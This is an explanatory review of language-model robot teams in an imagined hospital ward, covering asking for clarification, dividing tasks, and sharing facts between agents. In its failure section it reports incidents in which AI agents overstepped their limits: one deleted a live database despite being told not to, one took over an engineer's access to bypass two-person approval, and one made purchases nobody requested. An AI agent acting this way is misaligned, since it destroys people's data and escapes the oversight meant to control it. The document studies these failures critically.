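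S-ATLAS was tested on 110 simulated household jobs with up to 15 robots. With GPT-3.5 and a 90% target, the team's plans were right 94.6% of the time, and the robots asked questions on 4.4% of decisions. Raising the target to 95% increased that share to 8.1%. Three robots working for ten steps make 30 decisions, so even the lower rate would mean more than one question on average in a job of that size.

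Planning for each robot separately had a clear advantage over having one model choose for all the robots. Each robot had 28 possible actions, so two robots had 784 joint actions and 15 robots had about 5 × 10²¹. In a test with two robots and a small Llama 3 model, the joint planner requested help on about 30% of decisions, while S-ATLAS, which plans separately, requested it on about 8%. Planning separately also shows which robot needs help. The simulation assumed that every action succeeded and that the robots had the correct location of everything, and the models are now several generations old. The formula doesn't depend on the model, but the number of help requests does, so a current team might make far fewer.

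Training can also reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, point out that ordinary training doesn't account for the cut-off applied later. They added a penalty for cases in which a wrong option passes the cut-off along with the right one. When the right option doesn't pass, no penalty applies and training focuses on accuracy. In tests with one robot at a time, the retrained models needed less help than models trained in other ways, including in hardware tests under conditions unlike those used for training.

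All of these systems ask whenever more than one option remains, even if the answer would make no practical difference. In *Uncertainty Mitigation and Intent Inference*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a drone that first settles which object a person means, asking if necessary, and then asks about obstacles only if the answer could change its route. It works out the best route for each combination of passable and blocked obstacles, then finds the sequence of questions with the lowest expected penalty. Each interruption carries a high fixed penalty and each extra obstacle in the same question adds a low one, so asking about several obstacles at once can lower the total. The drone stops asking once every remaining possibility leads to the same route.

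In a laboratory rescue exercise with three spoken commands, the system that asked only when the answer could affect its plan succeeded every time, with an average of 1.3 questions. A version that asked about everything also succeeded every time but averaged 2.7 questions, and one that never asked succeeded once. Three commands are too few to establish a success rate, but the principle is sound. For example, the ward's team shouldn't ask whether the east lift is working if its route to room 12 doesn't use the lift. In larger teams, a separate component can handle the questions, as InteractGen's clarification module does.

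### Inferring a goal from actions

People also reveal what they want by what they do. Suppose the scheduling agent thinks it equally likely that the nurse wants the tea now and that she wants it after the blood test. Then she clears Mrs Hale's bedside table. If she would do that 60% of the time when she wanted the tea now, and 20% of the time when she wanted it later, Bayes' rule gives

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

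so "now" rises from 50% to 75%. The hard part is estimating how likely each action would be under each goal.

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, used a language model to estimate a person's hidden goal. In their August 2026 study, a person and a robot arm took turns building a structure from coloured blocks. Each had a private picture of how the structure should look from one side, and neither picture alone determined the whole structure. For each picture the person might have, the model predicted what the person would do, compared the predictions with the person's actual moves and updated the probability of that picture. The person and the robot could also talk, and a rule-based program rejected physically impossible moves.

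Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. They needed 5.2 steps on average with goal inference and 6.4 without it, and everyone finished with both versions. The third version used a policy trained in advance by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Only one student finished with it, and the other four gave up in frustration. Average trust scores were 68.6 before the experiment, then 84.9 with goal inference, 81.1 without it and 57.1 with the trained policy.

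With five participants, a difference of 1.2 steps is only weak evidence that goal inference helps. The model's task was also easier than that of a ward's agents would be, because it chose among four possible pictures, one of which was always right.

The simulations in the same study may be more useful to designers. Pairs of trained policies succeeded in all ten attempts, and pairs of language-model planners succeeded in six of ten. A language-model planner paired with a trained policy failed every time. Agents that coordinate well with partners like themselves can evidently coordinate badly with others, so a team's success in tests among its own agents is weak evidence that it will work well with a nurse.

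Goals also change during a job. The second half of the study by Fang and colleagues handles this with a simpler method that infers the person's goal without a language model. The drone scores each remaining task by how close the person is to it and whether they are heading towards it, then combines this with its earlier estimate so that one stray step doesn't change the result. If the person seems to be heading for a task that needs two, the drone joins in; otherwise it takes a different task. In the laboratory, where a person steered a ground vehicle, the drone's best guess was right 95% of the time, and the pair finished in 20.6 seconds instead of 27.6. In simulation, accuracy fell from 91% to 71% when people moved ambiguously.

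The ward needs an agent that can switch from guessing to asking when it becomes unsure, and this drone can't yet do that. Movement is also little help in filling some of the gaps in the nurse's request. For example, seeing a nurse walk towards room 12 doesn't help with the question of sugar.

### When patient, nurse and family disagree

Suppose the nurse confirms black tea without sugar, Mrs Hale asks the delivery robot for two sugars, and her daughter tells the kitchen robot that her mother shouldn't have caffeine after lunch. These instructions conflict, so the team doesn't know what to do even though it has understood everyone correctly.

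Calibrated asking can't resolve this, because its formula needs a right answer for every past case. If nurses labelled the 400 cases, the formula guarantees that the team will usually do what nurses want, whereas labels from patients would have led to a different guarantee. Asking another question doesn't resolve it either, since the answer depends on whom the robot asks, and a compromise of one sugar would satisfy nobody.

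The three people differ in what they can decide. The nurse is responsible for Mrs Hale's care and knows about the diabetes and the blood test. Mrs Hale can say what she would like, and in many countries an adult who can make her own decisions may ignore dietary advice. Her daughter may know useful things about her, but being a relative doesn't usually give her authority to decide. The teamwork requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected include a human's final authority, but a ward still has to decide which human has it for which question. A cautious team would hold off on the sugar, tell Mrs Hale that it is passing her request to the nurse, and pass on the daughter's remark as information. The nurse and Mrs Hale can then decide together.

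There is almost no evidence on how often teams get this wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026) studied 695 publicly reported failures between people and AI agents, and none involved an agent acting for people with conflicting interests. That may only be because few such agents were in use or because nobody reported their failures. The researchers think this situation is the one most likely to require a new category in their classification.

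### Why aligning each agent is not enough

Developers usually align one model at a time, by training it to follow instructions and respect people's preferences. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, argue that a team of such models can still do something nobody wants. Agents may have different information, or may differ in how they interpret a message or weigh speed against safety. The paper gives the example of a warning to "slow down due to road conditions", which several self-driving cars might each interpret reasonably but differently, with dangerous results. It also notes that a team's plan can depend on which agent speaks first. S-ATLAS gives some support for this, because changing the order of the robots was enough to remove the uncertainty in two of five difficult cases.

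The position paper has no experiments, but an example can test its logic. Suppose a doctor limits Mrs Hale to 600 ml of fluid for the afternoon, and all three agents know this. The nurse orders tea through the scheduling agent, Mrs Hale asks the delivery robot for water, and her daughter asks the kitchen robot for juice. Each drink is 250 ml. Each agent checks that its drink is below the limit and serves it. Mrs Hale receives 750 ml, which is over the limit, even though each agent did what its user asked and respected the limit as far as it knew.

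Instructing each agent to check what the others have served is a good idea, but even a well-aligned agent can do this only if the team keeps a shared total. Testing each agent alone would not reveal that the total was missing.

The argument is weaker when one central planner handles every request, since it can track the total itself. The alignment of individual agents also still matters, because a shared total won't help if the scheduling agent misreads 600 ml as 6,000 ml and the others rely on it. Developers should therefore test both the whole team and each agent against what people want. S-ATLAS partly does this by calibrating on complete team plans. If the right plan in a calibration case stops after two drinks, a third would count as an error.

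### How intent gets lost in use

Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied failures from 2016 to 2026 recorded in two public databases. They sorted them into 12 kinds, grouped by whether the trouble arose during the interaction, after something had gone wrong or over a longer period. One incident can count under several kinds. The ward examples here are hypothetical.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | On the ward |
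|---|---|---|
| **During the interaction** | | |
| Unclear agent role | 88 | Mrs Hale takes the agent's voice for a nurse's |
| Unclear provenance | 224 | The nurse can't tell whether "no sugar" came from the care notes |
| Limited visibility | 38 | Nobody knows that a second cup is on its way |
| Insufficient control | 81 | The nurse can shut down the team but can't pause one delivery |
| Boundary violation | 261 | The nurse asks what Mrs Hale drinks, and the team brings her a cup |
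| **When something is wrong** | | |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | The log records the wrong tea as a success |
| No timely intervention | 60 | The nurse notices the sugar as Mrs Hale drinks it |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | The nurse says "stop" and the robot drives on |
| No effective repair | 42 | Mrs Hale has already drunk the tea |
| **Over time** | | |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | The team starts adding biscuits because patients like them |
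| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | The team still reads Mrs Hale's notes after she goes home |
| Unhealthy dependency | 54 | Nurses stop checking drinks against the notes |

The counts reflect what journalists and the public reported, so they aren't failure rates. Most of the incidents also involved software and not robots.

Boundary violations, the most common kind, often begin with an unstated limit. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. He hadn't told it not to buy any because that limit was too obvious to mention. Another user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

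Agents don't always obey a stated limit. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Wang, Zhu and colleagues observe that an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against its other instructions. A prohibition is harder to break if someone turns it into a formal rule that separate software enforces.

Authority can also pass to an agent without anyone intending it. Amazon's Kiro agent took over an engineer's access rights while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve such changes. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. On the ward, an agent that a nurse has authorised to order drinks shouldn't also gain her authority to change a care plan.

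All 12 kinds of failure occurred both when people took part at every step and when agents worked mostly alone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that how much an agent does between contacts with people shapes a failure more than the model's competence does. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from reviewing past incidents, and the more independent agents were also mostly newer. To test this, an experiment would have to keep the model and the task the same and change only how often people take part.

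The timing of failures fits their explanation. Of the 60 incidents in which people saw a problem but had no chance to stop it, 54 involved agents working mostly alone. One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. A nurse can correct a robot while it is still in the corridor, but asking about sugar helps only before Mrs Hale drinks the tea.

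## Dividing the work between robots and people

Once the nurse has confirmed black tea without sugar, the scheduling agent has to turn the order into jobs. It lists the subtasks, notes which ones have to wait for others, and finds a robot or a person for each. With illustrative times, the plan might look like this:

| Step | Who | Minutes | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to the kitchen | Delivery robot | 2 | – |
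| 2. Make the tea | Kitchen robot | 4 | – |
| 3. Set the cup on the tray | Kitchen robot | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 4. Open the fire door | Porter | 3 | – |
| 5. Drive to room 12 | Delivery robot | 3 | 3 and 4 |
| 6. Put the cup within reach | Porter | 1 | 5 |

The steps take 14 minutes if done one after another. Steps 1, 2 and 4 can start together, which shortens the job to 9 minutes, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps (4 + 1 + 3 + 1). The porter could start on the door two minutes late without delaying the tea.

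Leaving out a dependency can ruin the plan. If step 3 waited only for the tea and the delivery robot was late, the kitchen robot would set the cup down where the tray should have been. Language models have performed worse on tasks with such constraints. In *PARTNR*, a benchmark of simulated household tasks (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), success was 27% lower on tasks with a required order than on unconstrained ones, and 20% lower on tasks that included steps the robot could not do.

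### Choosing who does a step

A robot that can do a step may still be a poor choice for it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built MICoBot, a single real robot that divides household jobs with one person. It gives each step two costs:

cost to the robot = expected time, counting a failure as a long delay

cost to the person = α × expected time / p

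Here α is how much more a person's time is worth than the robot's, and p is the estimated probability that the person will agree to help. MICoBot picks the division with the lowest total cost that also respects the person's stated wishes. It learned in simulation how long the robot takes, and a language model estimates p from the conversation so far.

Suppose the kitchen robot needs 60 seconds to find a clean cup, succeeds 80% of the time and loses 300 seconds when it fails. Its expected time is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 300 = 108 seconds. A nurse could find one in 20 seconds. If α, the weight on her time, is 4 and she agrees to help 90% of the time, her weighted time is about 89 seconds, so the robot asks her. If she agrees only half the time, her weighted time is 160 seconds and the robot looks for the cup itself.

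Eighteen people each worked with MICoBot and with a plain GPT-4o planner on one of three jobs, such as packing a gift box. MICoBot finished 78% of the jobs and the plain planner 28%, largely because the plain planner gave the robot steps it couldn't do. MICoBot's users also did more of the steps, 40% compared with 18%. Which steps they did mattered too, since a random division with the same share of human work did worse. Yu and colleagues also calculated that only 44% of jobs would succeed if the robot attempted every step it had any chance of completing and a perfectly willing person did the rest.

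MICoBot follows a fixed order and does one step at a time, so it can't run steps in parallel as the ward's plan does.

### InteractGen, a team with five jobs

InteractGen divides work among several robots and several people. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Monolithic Foundation Models into Embodied Multi-Agent Architectures for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested it in a 400-square-metre laboratory and office. Two of its robots carry lockers, one carries a tray, and two have arms, one on wheels and one on four legs. None has an agent of its own. Five agents share the thinking for all of them:

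| Agent | Job | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Asks about unclear requests and judges whether the last plan worked | DeepSeek-R1, plus a small Llama model trained to ask questions |
| Perceiver | Updates the description of the situation from sensors and chat messages | GPT-4o |
| Planner | Breaks the request into skills, with their order | Qwen3-8B, specially trained |
| Assigner | Gives each step to a robot or a person | GPT-4o |
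| Validator | Accepts or rejects the assignments before anything moves | DeepSeek-R1 |

The agents share a memory with two parts. The short-term part holds the current request, recent messages and facts such as where a robot is. The long-term part is a network of people, objects, equipment and places, linked by relations such as who owns a stapler. Each person's entry also records whether they are available. The perceiver edits these entries as things change, so the other agents read a short summary instead of a growing log.

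The assigner gives a step to a person only when no robot can do it. After each round of action, the manager compares the result with the plan. If something has gone wrong, the perceiver gathers more information and the planner tries again. In one case, a robot took a document to Carl's office for his signature but didn't meet him, and nobody had opened its locker. A group chat showed that he was in room 401E, so the planner sent the robot there and he signed the document.

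The planner was trained in three stages. It first learned from 5,000 annotated plans. Reinforcement learning then rewarded plans whose skills, details and order matched a reference plan. Finally, it wrote ten plans for each of 500 further tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered out the bad ones, and the planner trained on the rest.

On 167 real tasks, each run three times, InteractGen succeeded 70% of the time. The next best systems, HMCF and CaPo, reached 51% and 50%. InteractGen was also the fastest, averaging 970 seconds per task, while CaPo, the next fastest, averaged 1,367.

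### How much of the lead comes from the team

The other systems all ran on GPT-4o, while InteractGen used several models and its own trained planner. Sun and colleagues also ran InteractGen with GPT-4o as the planner, which makes the comparison fairer. InteractGen's success rate on the real tasks then fell to 57%. So about 13 points of its 19-point lead over HMCF came from the trained planner, and about 6 from everything else.

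Even that 6-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of having five agents, because this version still used DeepSeek-R1 for two of them and the specially trained Llama model for clarification. With only 167 tasks, the gap could also be due to chance. The time saving is clearer, as the GPT-4o version took 1,137 seconds, still 17% less than CaPo.

The tasks also suited InteractGen, because many involved vague requests or people who had gone elsewhere, and the researchers had designed it for these problems. They gave several rival systems an added action for asking people for help, but those systems seldom used it. Rarely asking for help is a weakness in an office, though better instructions might have fixed some of it.

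Removing one agent at a time gives more direct evidence about the design. Each time, the researchers replaced the missing agent with a short prompt to the assigner. The success rate fell from 68% to 45% without the planner, 58% without the perceiver, 60% without the validator and 61% without the manager. The 68% matches neither the 70% on real tasks nor the full system's 77% in simulation, so the sizes of the drops are more useful than the success rates themselves. The drops suggest that every job matters, planning most of all. They don't establish that each job needs a separate agent, because a short prompt is a weak substitute for an agent, and removing the planner also removed its training.

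The single-agent baseline here, ReAct, succeeded only 13% of the time, but it ran on GPT-4o and controlled the robots one after another. A better test would give the single agent the same models, tools, memory and computing budget as the team. Kim, Gu and colleagues did this for software tasks.

### Three months in an office

Sun and colleagues then ran InteractGen for three months in a shared university office, where people sent it requests by chat. Across 873 valid survey responses, satisfaction was 73%, and 81% of respondents agreed that the system made them more productive. Respondents rated the reduction in their labour 4.8 out of 5 and their comfort with the system's requests 4.2.

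None of these figures measures reliability. The study reports no success rate for the three months, so the best estimate is still the 70% from the controlled tests. The researchers chose the tasks for those tests. Satisfaction can differ from success. A nurse might be pleased with a prompt robot that brought Mrs Hale the wrong tea, or annoyed by one that brought the right tea after asking three questions. Some people may have given more than one of the 873 responses, and people who had given up on the system may have been less likely to respond.

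People did 31% of the subtasks, mainly those that needed dexterity or judgement, while mobile robots did 42% and robots with arms 22%. The human share is nearly a third, though Sun and colleagues call it lightweight, and it may understate people's effort, because finding a document and signing it could take longer than the robot's whole journey.

Still, the study ran for months with ordinary requests, so it is good evidence that office workers will put up with a robot team that sometimes asks them for help.

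### One planner or a negotiation

InteractGen plans centrally, even though five agents contribute to the plan. If ten robots' agents negotiated instead, each posting one message per round and reading all the others, they would read 10 × 9 = 90 messages per round. A central planner would receive ten reports and send ten assignments. Negotiating robots can also settle on inconsistent plans, such as two robots going for the same cup.

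In PARTNR, one model directing both a robot and a simulated person needed 2,298 simulation steps per task. Two models that planned separately and didn't talk needed 3,295, more than the 2,519 that one agent needed alone. The success rate was 73% or 74% in all three arrangements. The lack of coordination therefore slowed the agents down, mostly because they repeated each other's work or did things the task didn't need.

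In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) let agents in PARTNR send each other messages and tested three models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agents almost stopped choosing the same action at the same time, but success fell from 71% to 53%. About two thirds of the objects in their messages were ones that neither agent had seen, so they were planning around objects that might not exist. Success also fell with the other two models. Choosing the same action less often is therefore not proof of better teamwork, though all three models are old and newer ones may hallucinate less.

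Team size also matters. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared arrangements in simulated homes with up to five agents. In pairs, most models did best when one agent led by collecting reports and assigning actions, although GPT-5.4 did about as well when the agents told each other their plans. As teams grew, the leader became a bottleneck and the leaderless teams caught up. However, in leaderless teams of five agents using one of the Qwen models, duplicate attempts to grab an object rose to 57.4%.

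Liu and colleagues also examined the messages agents sent. On tasks that agents could do in parallel, success was 12 points higher in runs with specific requests, such as asking a teammate to grab a particular object, but only 2 points higher in runs where agents assigned broad responsibilities, such as a room each. On tasks that required handovers, success was lower in runs with broad assignments. These correlations may not be causal, since harder tasks may prompt different messages, but there is little downside to having agents on a ward make specific requests.

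Harder jobs may also favour separate planners. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) tested two simulated vehicles and found that central planning took less computation, but the gap narrowed as tasks became more complex. Some designs combine central and separate planning. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), robots introduce themselves, propose a division of labour and write campaign speeches to become leader.

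For a ward with two robots, a central planner is the sensible default. Each robot should be able to finish or safely abandon its current step without new instructions, in case the planner fails. The central model also limits the quality of the plan, and *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) points out that every robot must send its observations to the centre.

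That becomes a privacy problem when the robots have different owners. Suppose an outside contractor owns the delivery robot. A planner run by the contractor would need Mrs Hale's care notes to choose her drink. If the hospital's agents choose the drink and pass on only "take this cup to room 12", the contractor never learns that she has diabetes. Negotiation makes this separation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because an agent might mention the diabetes while explaining why the tea is urgent. *MAGPIE* (2025) tests software agents on this dilemma with tasks they can't solve if they withhold all their users' private information. For robots, it is safer never to give the contractor's agent the care notes, because then it can't reveal them.

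### Working with real people

In the PARTNR experiments described so far, a language model controlled the simulated person. Chang and colleagues also recruited 129 people to do this with a keyboard and mouse. Some worked alone, some with another person controlling the robot, and some with a model controlling it.

| Who did the task | Steps | Success | Robot's share of subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
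| One person | 3,047 | 93% | – |
| Two people | 2,370 | 93% | 59% |
| Person and large Llama model | 4,268 | 91% | 16% |
| Person and small, trained Llama model | 3,443 | 92% | 26% |

People working with a human partner needed 22% fewer steps than people working alone. The better model partner did a quarter of the work but made the job 13% longer than it was for a person alone. The smaller model responded 8.6 times as fast as the large one, which probably explains much of its advantage. Success rates stayed high because people worked around the models' mistakes, so a ward that measured only completed jobs would miss the extra work for its staff.

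These results are out of date because the models are from 2024. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on the same benchmark in October 2026. The best pair completed 83.6% of tasks, compared with 73% for the 2024 models that planned separately. Both figures are for robots with flawless movement and perception. In the 2024 tests, success fell to 57% when the robots used learned skills, and to 30% when they also had to recognise objects themselves.

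The 2026 study doesn't show whether a current robot partner would save a real person time, because a model again played the person. The MICoBot and InteractGen studies don't show this either, because neither timed people doing the same jobs alone.

An even division of labour can still leave the person working alone at the end. In the newer study, the robot completed 52% to 61% of the subtasks in every set-up, yet it usually finished before the simulated person. This was probably because only the person could clean, fill or switch on objects, and those steps often came after the robot had moved them. Szlatincsán and colleagues found that the simulated person spent less time finishing alone when the agents could see each other's actions and share what they knew about objects. The ward's plan also includes a late step for a person. The porter opens the door early, then has to be at room 12 several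 minutes later to move the cup. If a nurse will already be in the room, asking her to move it would spare him the trip.

### People who can say no

Sun and colleagues describe people as "deployable agents" who can take on subtasks as robots do. This works well for planning. InteractGen's simulator includes people who are busy or don't reply, so the planner has to find another way. In one real task, the team asked Bob for tissues, but he was off-site and had left them on his desk. A camera confirmed they were there, and a robot with an arm fetched them.

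A robot can reasonably try again after its gripper slips, but asking Mrs Hale again to hold a door after she has declined puts pressure on her. MICoBot raised acceptance of its requests from 55% to 86% through conversation, and in one harmless exchange it persuaded a reluctant user to open a package by offering to bring the scissors and explaining that it couldn't open the package itself. However, a trial ended if the person twice refused a step that the robot couldn't do, so a firm refusal counted against the system. A hospital should judge requests differently. The robot can explain why it needs help and offer to do part of the job, but after a clear refusal it should look for someone else.

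Whether someone may refuse a chore depends on their role. Patients and visitors haven't agreed to work for the ward, so they should be free to turn down any chore, and Mrs Hale should still get her tea after declining one. Opening doors may be part of the porter's job, but he still needs a quick way to decline when he is helping a patient. If he declines often, a human manager should find out why before anyone treats it as poor performance. This matters even more where an agent manages paid staff.

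Assigning chores by willingness can also be unfair. Suppose two porters could each open a door in two minutes, one agrees 90% of the time and the other 45%, and α is 3. MICoBot's formula gives the first a score of 3 × 2 / 0.9 ≈ 6.7 and the second 3 × 2 / 0.45 ≈ 13.3. The porter with the lower score gets the job, so the more willing porter gets every job. This problem didn't arise in MICoBot's trials because each had only one person. One remedy is to add to each porter's score the minutes he has already worked for the robots during the shift. The more willing porter would get the first four jobs, after which his score would be 14.7 and the fifth would go to his colleague.

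InteractGen's users described its requests as neutral and fair, and some people may find it easier to take a request from a machine than from a demanding colleague. But users could feel fairly treated and still do more than their share of the work. To check, the office would need a record of who received each request, how long it took and who said no, which the study doesn't report.

People also need to agree to the monitoring that lets agents assign them tasks. InteractGen links each person to a chat account and uses their messages to judge where they are and whether they are free, which is how it found Carl. On a ward, agents using this method would read staff conversations to find an idle porter. A button that marks the porter as free would give the scheduling agent most of the information it needs, and the porter could switch the button off.

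## Sharing what each agent knows before a joint decision

Dividing work well among agents doesn't ensure that each one has the facts it needs. Suppose the kettle breaks, and the kitchen robot pours Mrs Hale's black tea from an unmarked green carton. The delivery robot unloaded those cartons in the morning and saw that their box was labelled "sweetened". The scheduling agent knows that her tea must have no sugar, but its order said only "black tea". All three agents know that she wants black tea and that the cup contains black tea, so each has good reason to go ahead. The danger becomes clear only when someone combines the three facts that the agents hold separately.

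In what social psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts that everyone has favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when members combine facts that each of them holds alone. People handle such cases badly. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups talked much more about facts they all had than about facts only one member had. These groups were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a review, describes a study from 2000 in which diagnostic teams also mentioned more shared than unshared information about their patients.

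Language models have the same trouble. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents choose between three places to shelter. The facts all four know favour two towns, one across a bridge and the other through a tunnel. Each agent also has one private fact: the river is just below the bridge, a dam is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a fire is blocking that truck. Together, the private facts rule out both towns, leaving the third option, a hill.

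After discussion, teams were right 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The agents could combine facts once they had them. When every GPT-4.1 agent had to disclose everything it knew in its first message, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem has persisted. In October 2026, *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of eight models on decisions drawn from legal, financial, medical and software documents. Splitting the decisive facts among a team lowered success by 22.9 percentage points, and making the agents find those facts in longer documents lowered it by another 19.9.

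Agents making a joint decision do better to exchange facts than opinions. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a case in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally common, each agent puts the chance of a match at 50% whatever it has seen, so they learn nothing by exchanging estimates. In a fuller version of this task, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sharing the facts gave it in all 60.

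### Robots with different views

Robots add cameras and movement to the problem. In November 2026, Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues studied it in simulation in *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks*. Each team had three robots, which ran separate vision-language models and had to decide together whether to proceed with an action or hold.

The formal model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which describes several decision-makers who share a goal but each perceive only part of the situation. The situation includes the scene, the facts that make the action safe or unsafe, the robots' positions and the number of inspections each has left. In each round, every robot receives its own camera image, its private facts and the messages from the round before. It then chooses a sensing action (such as turning its camera), a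 message and a vote. After the last round, the majority vote becomes the team's decision, and every robot gets the same reward for it. Calculating the best behaviour exactly is impractical for problems like these, so the vision-language models choose the sensing actions, messages and votes.

| Environment | Decision | Possible dangers | Where the facts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Serve a sandwich | Spoiled food, allergy | With the robots from the start |
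| Living room | Move a table into a children's room | Sharp objects, choking | With the robots, but they must infer the danger |
| Bedroom | Deliver a medication pack | Repeated dose, wrong formulation | In records that the robots must inspect in order |
| Hospital | Admit a patient to an MRI scanner | Unsafe implants or equipment | Spread over six rooms |

Each environment has 12 cases. Proceeding is right in six and holding in the other six, so a team that always held would score 50%.

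In free discussion, the robots posted messages on a shared board for ten rounds and decided for themselves what to say. Five models (Grok 4.3, Qwen3.8 27B, GPT-5.6 luna, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) averaged 75% in the kitchen, 61% in the living room and 49% in the bedroom, where they would have done as well by always holding.

The models were mostly capable of the reasoning itself. When every robot received all the images and all the private facts in the living room, GPT-5.6 luna's accuracy rose from 55% to 100%, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 65% to 98% and Sonnet 4.6's from 60% to 88%.

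### Six ways to lose a fact

Teymoorianfard and colleagues traced each necessary fact through the discussions that ended in a wrong decision. They excluded decisions that rested mainly on an invented fact or a misread image. The table gives the share of the remaining wrong decisions in which each failure occurred. A discussion can contain more than one failure.

| Failure | What happens | Kitchen | Living room | Bedroom |
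|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never obtained | No robot finds the fact in time | – | – | 88% |
| Never shared | A robot has the fact but doesn't pass it on | 62% | 21% | 34% |
| Shared late | The fact arrives after the choice that depended on it | 30% | 15% | 87% |
| Ignored | The team has the fact but doesn't use it | 7% | 35% | 38% |
| Contested and lost | A teammate disputes the fact and the team drops it | 6% | 25% | 11% |
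| Wrong reasoning | The team has the facts but draws the wrong conclusion | 11% | 23% | 16% |

Two language models did the labelling and agreed on at least 93% of labels for four of the failures. They agreed on only 80% for wrong reasoning, which makes that row the least dependable.

One kitchen case shows how a robot can fail to share a fact. Robot 1 knew that Bob reacts to cow's-milk cheese, but it had only bread on its plate. Robot 2 had a deep-yellow cheese. Robot 3 knew which colour of cheese comes from which milk, but it had a tomato and a sausage. Each robot compared what it knew with its own plate, found nothing wrong and voted to proceed. They spent the remaining rounds discussing whether they had all the ingredients. In 27 of 33 instances where a robot did not share a private fact, it had checked the fact only against its own plate or view.

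Hospital staff filter information in a similar way. In *Exploring reasoning mechanisms in ward rounds*, an intern explains that people share information with the group if they decide it is relevant. But a fact's relevance may depend on something only a colleague knows.

In the bedroom, the robots acted too soon. A care plan identifies the right medicine, and the medicine's package identifies the right dosing record. Each robot can inspect only one of two places. In all 60 free discussions, the robot responsible for the packages moved in the first round, before anyone could tell it what the plan said. It picked the wrong place half the time and couldn't try the other.

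### The HUDDLE protocol

HUDDLE, the protocol that Teymoorianfard and colleagues designed in response, divides the discussion into stages. For Bob's sandwich, it would work like this:

1. **Ground.** Each robot asks up to three questions about anything it finds unclear. Robot 2 might ask whether Bob can eat its cheese. Teammates answer only if they have evidence, and nobody votes yet.
2. **Share.** The robots first report their private facts, so the allergy and the meaning of the cheese's colour both reach the board. Then each reports at most three relevant things it can see. Robot 2 now knows that colour matters, and it reports that its cheese is deep yellow.
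3. **Assess.** Each robot lists the conditions for serving the sandwich and marks each one as satisfied, failed or unknown, using only reported evidence. Here, "safe for Bob's allergy" fails. For anything unknown, the robot writes an ordered plan for finding out. It then casts its first vote.
4. **Discuss.** The robots compare their assessments and revise their votes. In tasks with inspections, a robot announces each move one round before making it, so that teammates can object.
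5. **Challenge (optional).** If only a minority wants to hold, those robots have to confirm or change their votes. If any of them still wants to hold, the team holds.

HUDDLE raised average accuracy in all four environments. The largest gain for any one model was in the bedroom, where Sonnet 4.6 rose 42 percentage points, from 43% to 85%. The largest gains for any one model in the other environments were 38 points in the living room, 18 in the kitchen and 17 in the hospital. In the kitchen, the rate of unshared facts fell from 62% to 5%. Most of the improvement came before the challenge stage.

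The protocol also changed which mistakes the teams made. In the living room, teams approved 74% of the unsafe moves in free discussion and 9% when using HUDDLE with the challenge stage. But needless holds there rose from 4% to 17%, which matters when a patient is waiting for something.

The robots sometimes made the right decision without finding all the evidence for it. Sonnet 4.6 teams were right in 85% of bedroom runs, but every robot finished with the right decision and all the evidence in only 58%. Removing any one component of the protocol cut that second figure to between 21% and 38%, so a ward that adopted only the easiest stages would probably lose much of the benefit.

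### Why simpler fixes fell short

The researchers also tried simpler changes to free discussion. They told the robots to think step by step or to share everything. They varied who could message whom, the number of rounds (from one to 20) and the team size (three, five or seven robots). They also replaced the majority vote with a randomly chosen leader or gave confident robots more weight. None of these changes helped consistently across models and environments.

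Li, Naito and Shirado's Exchange-then-Decide protocol is a more demanding comparison. Each agent shares one or two important facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong, then all the agents vote. On their text tasks, the protocol raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80%. With robots, it beat free discussion in the living room and bedroom but did worse in the kitchen, and HUDDLE beat it in every room. A method that works for agents with written facts may therefore need changes for robots that must decide what in an image is worth mentioning.

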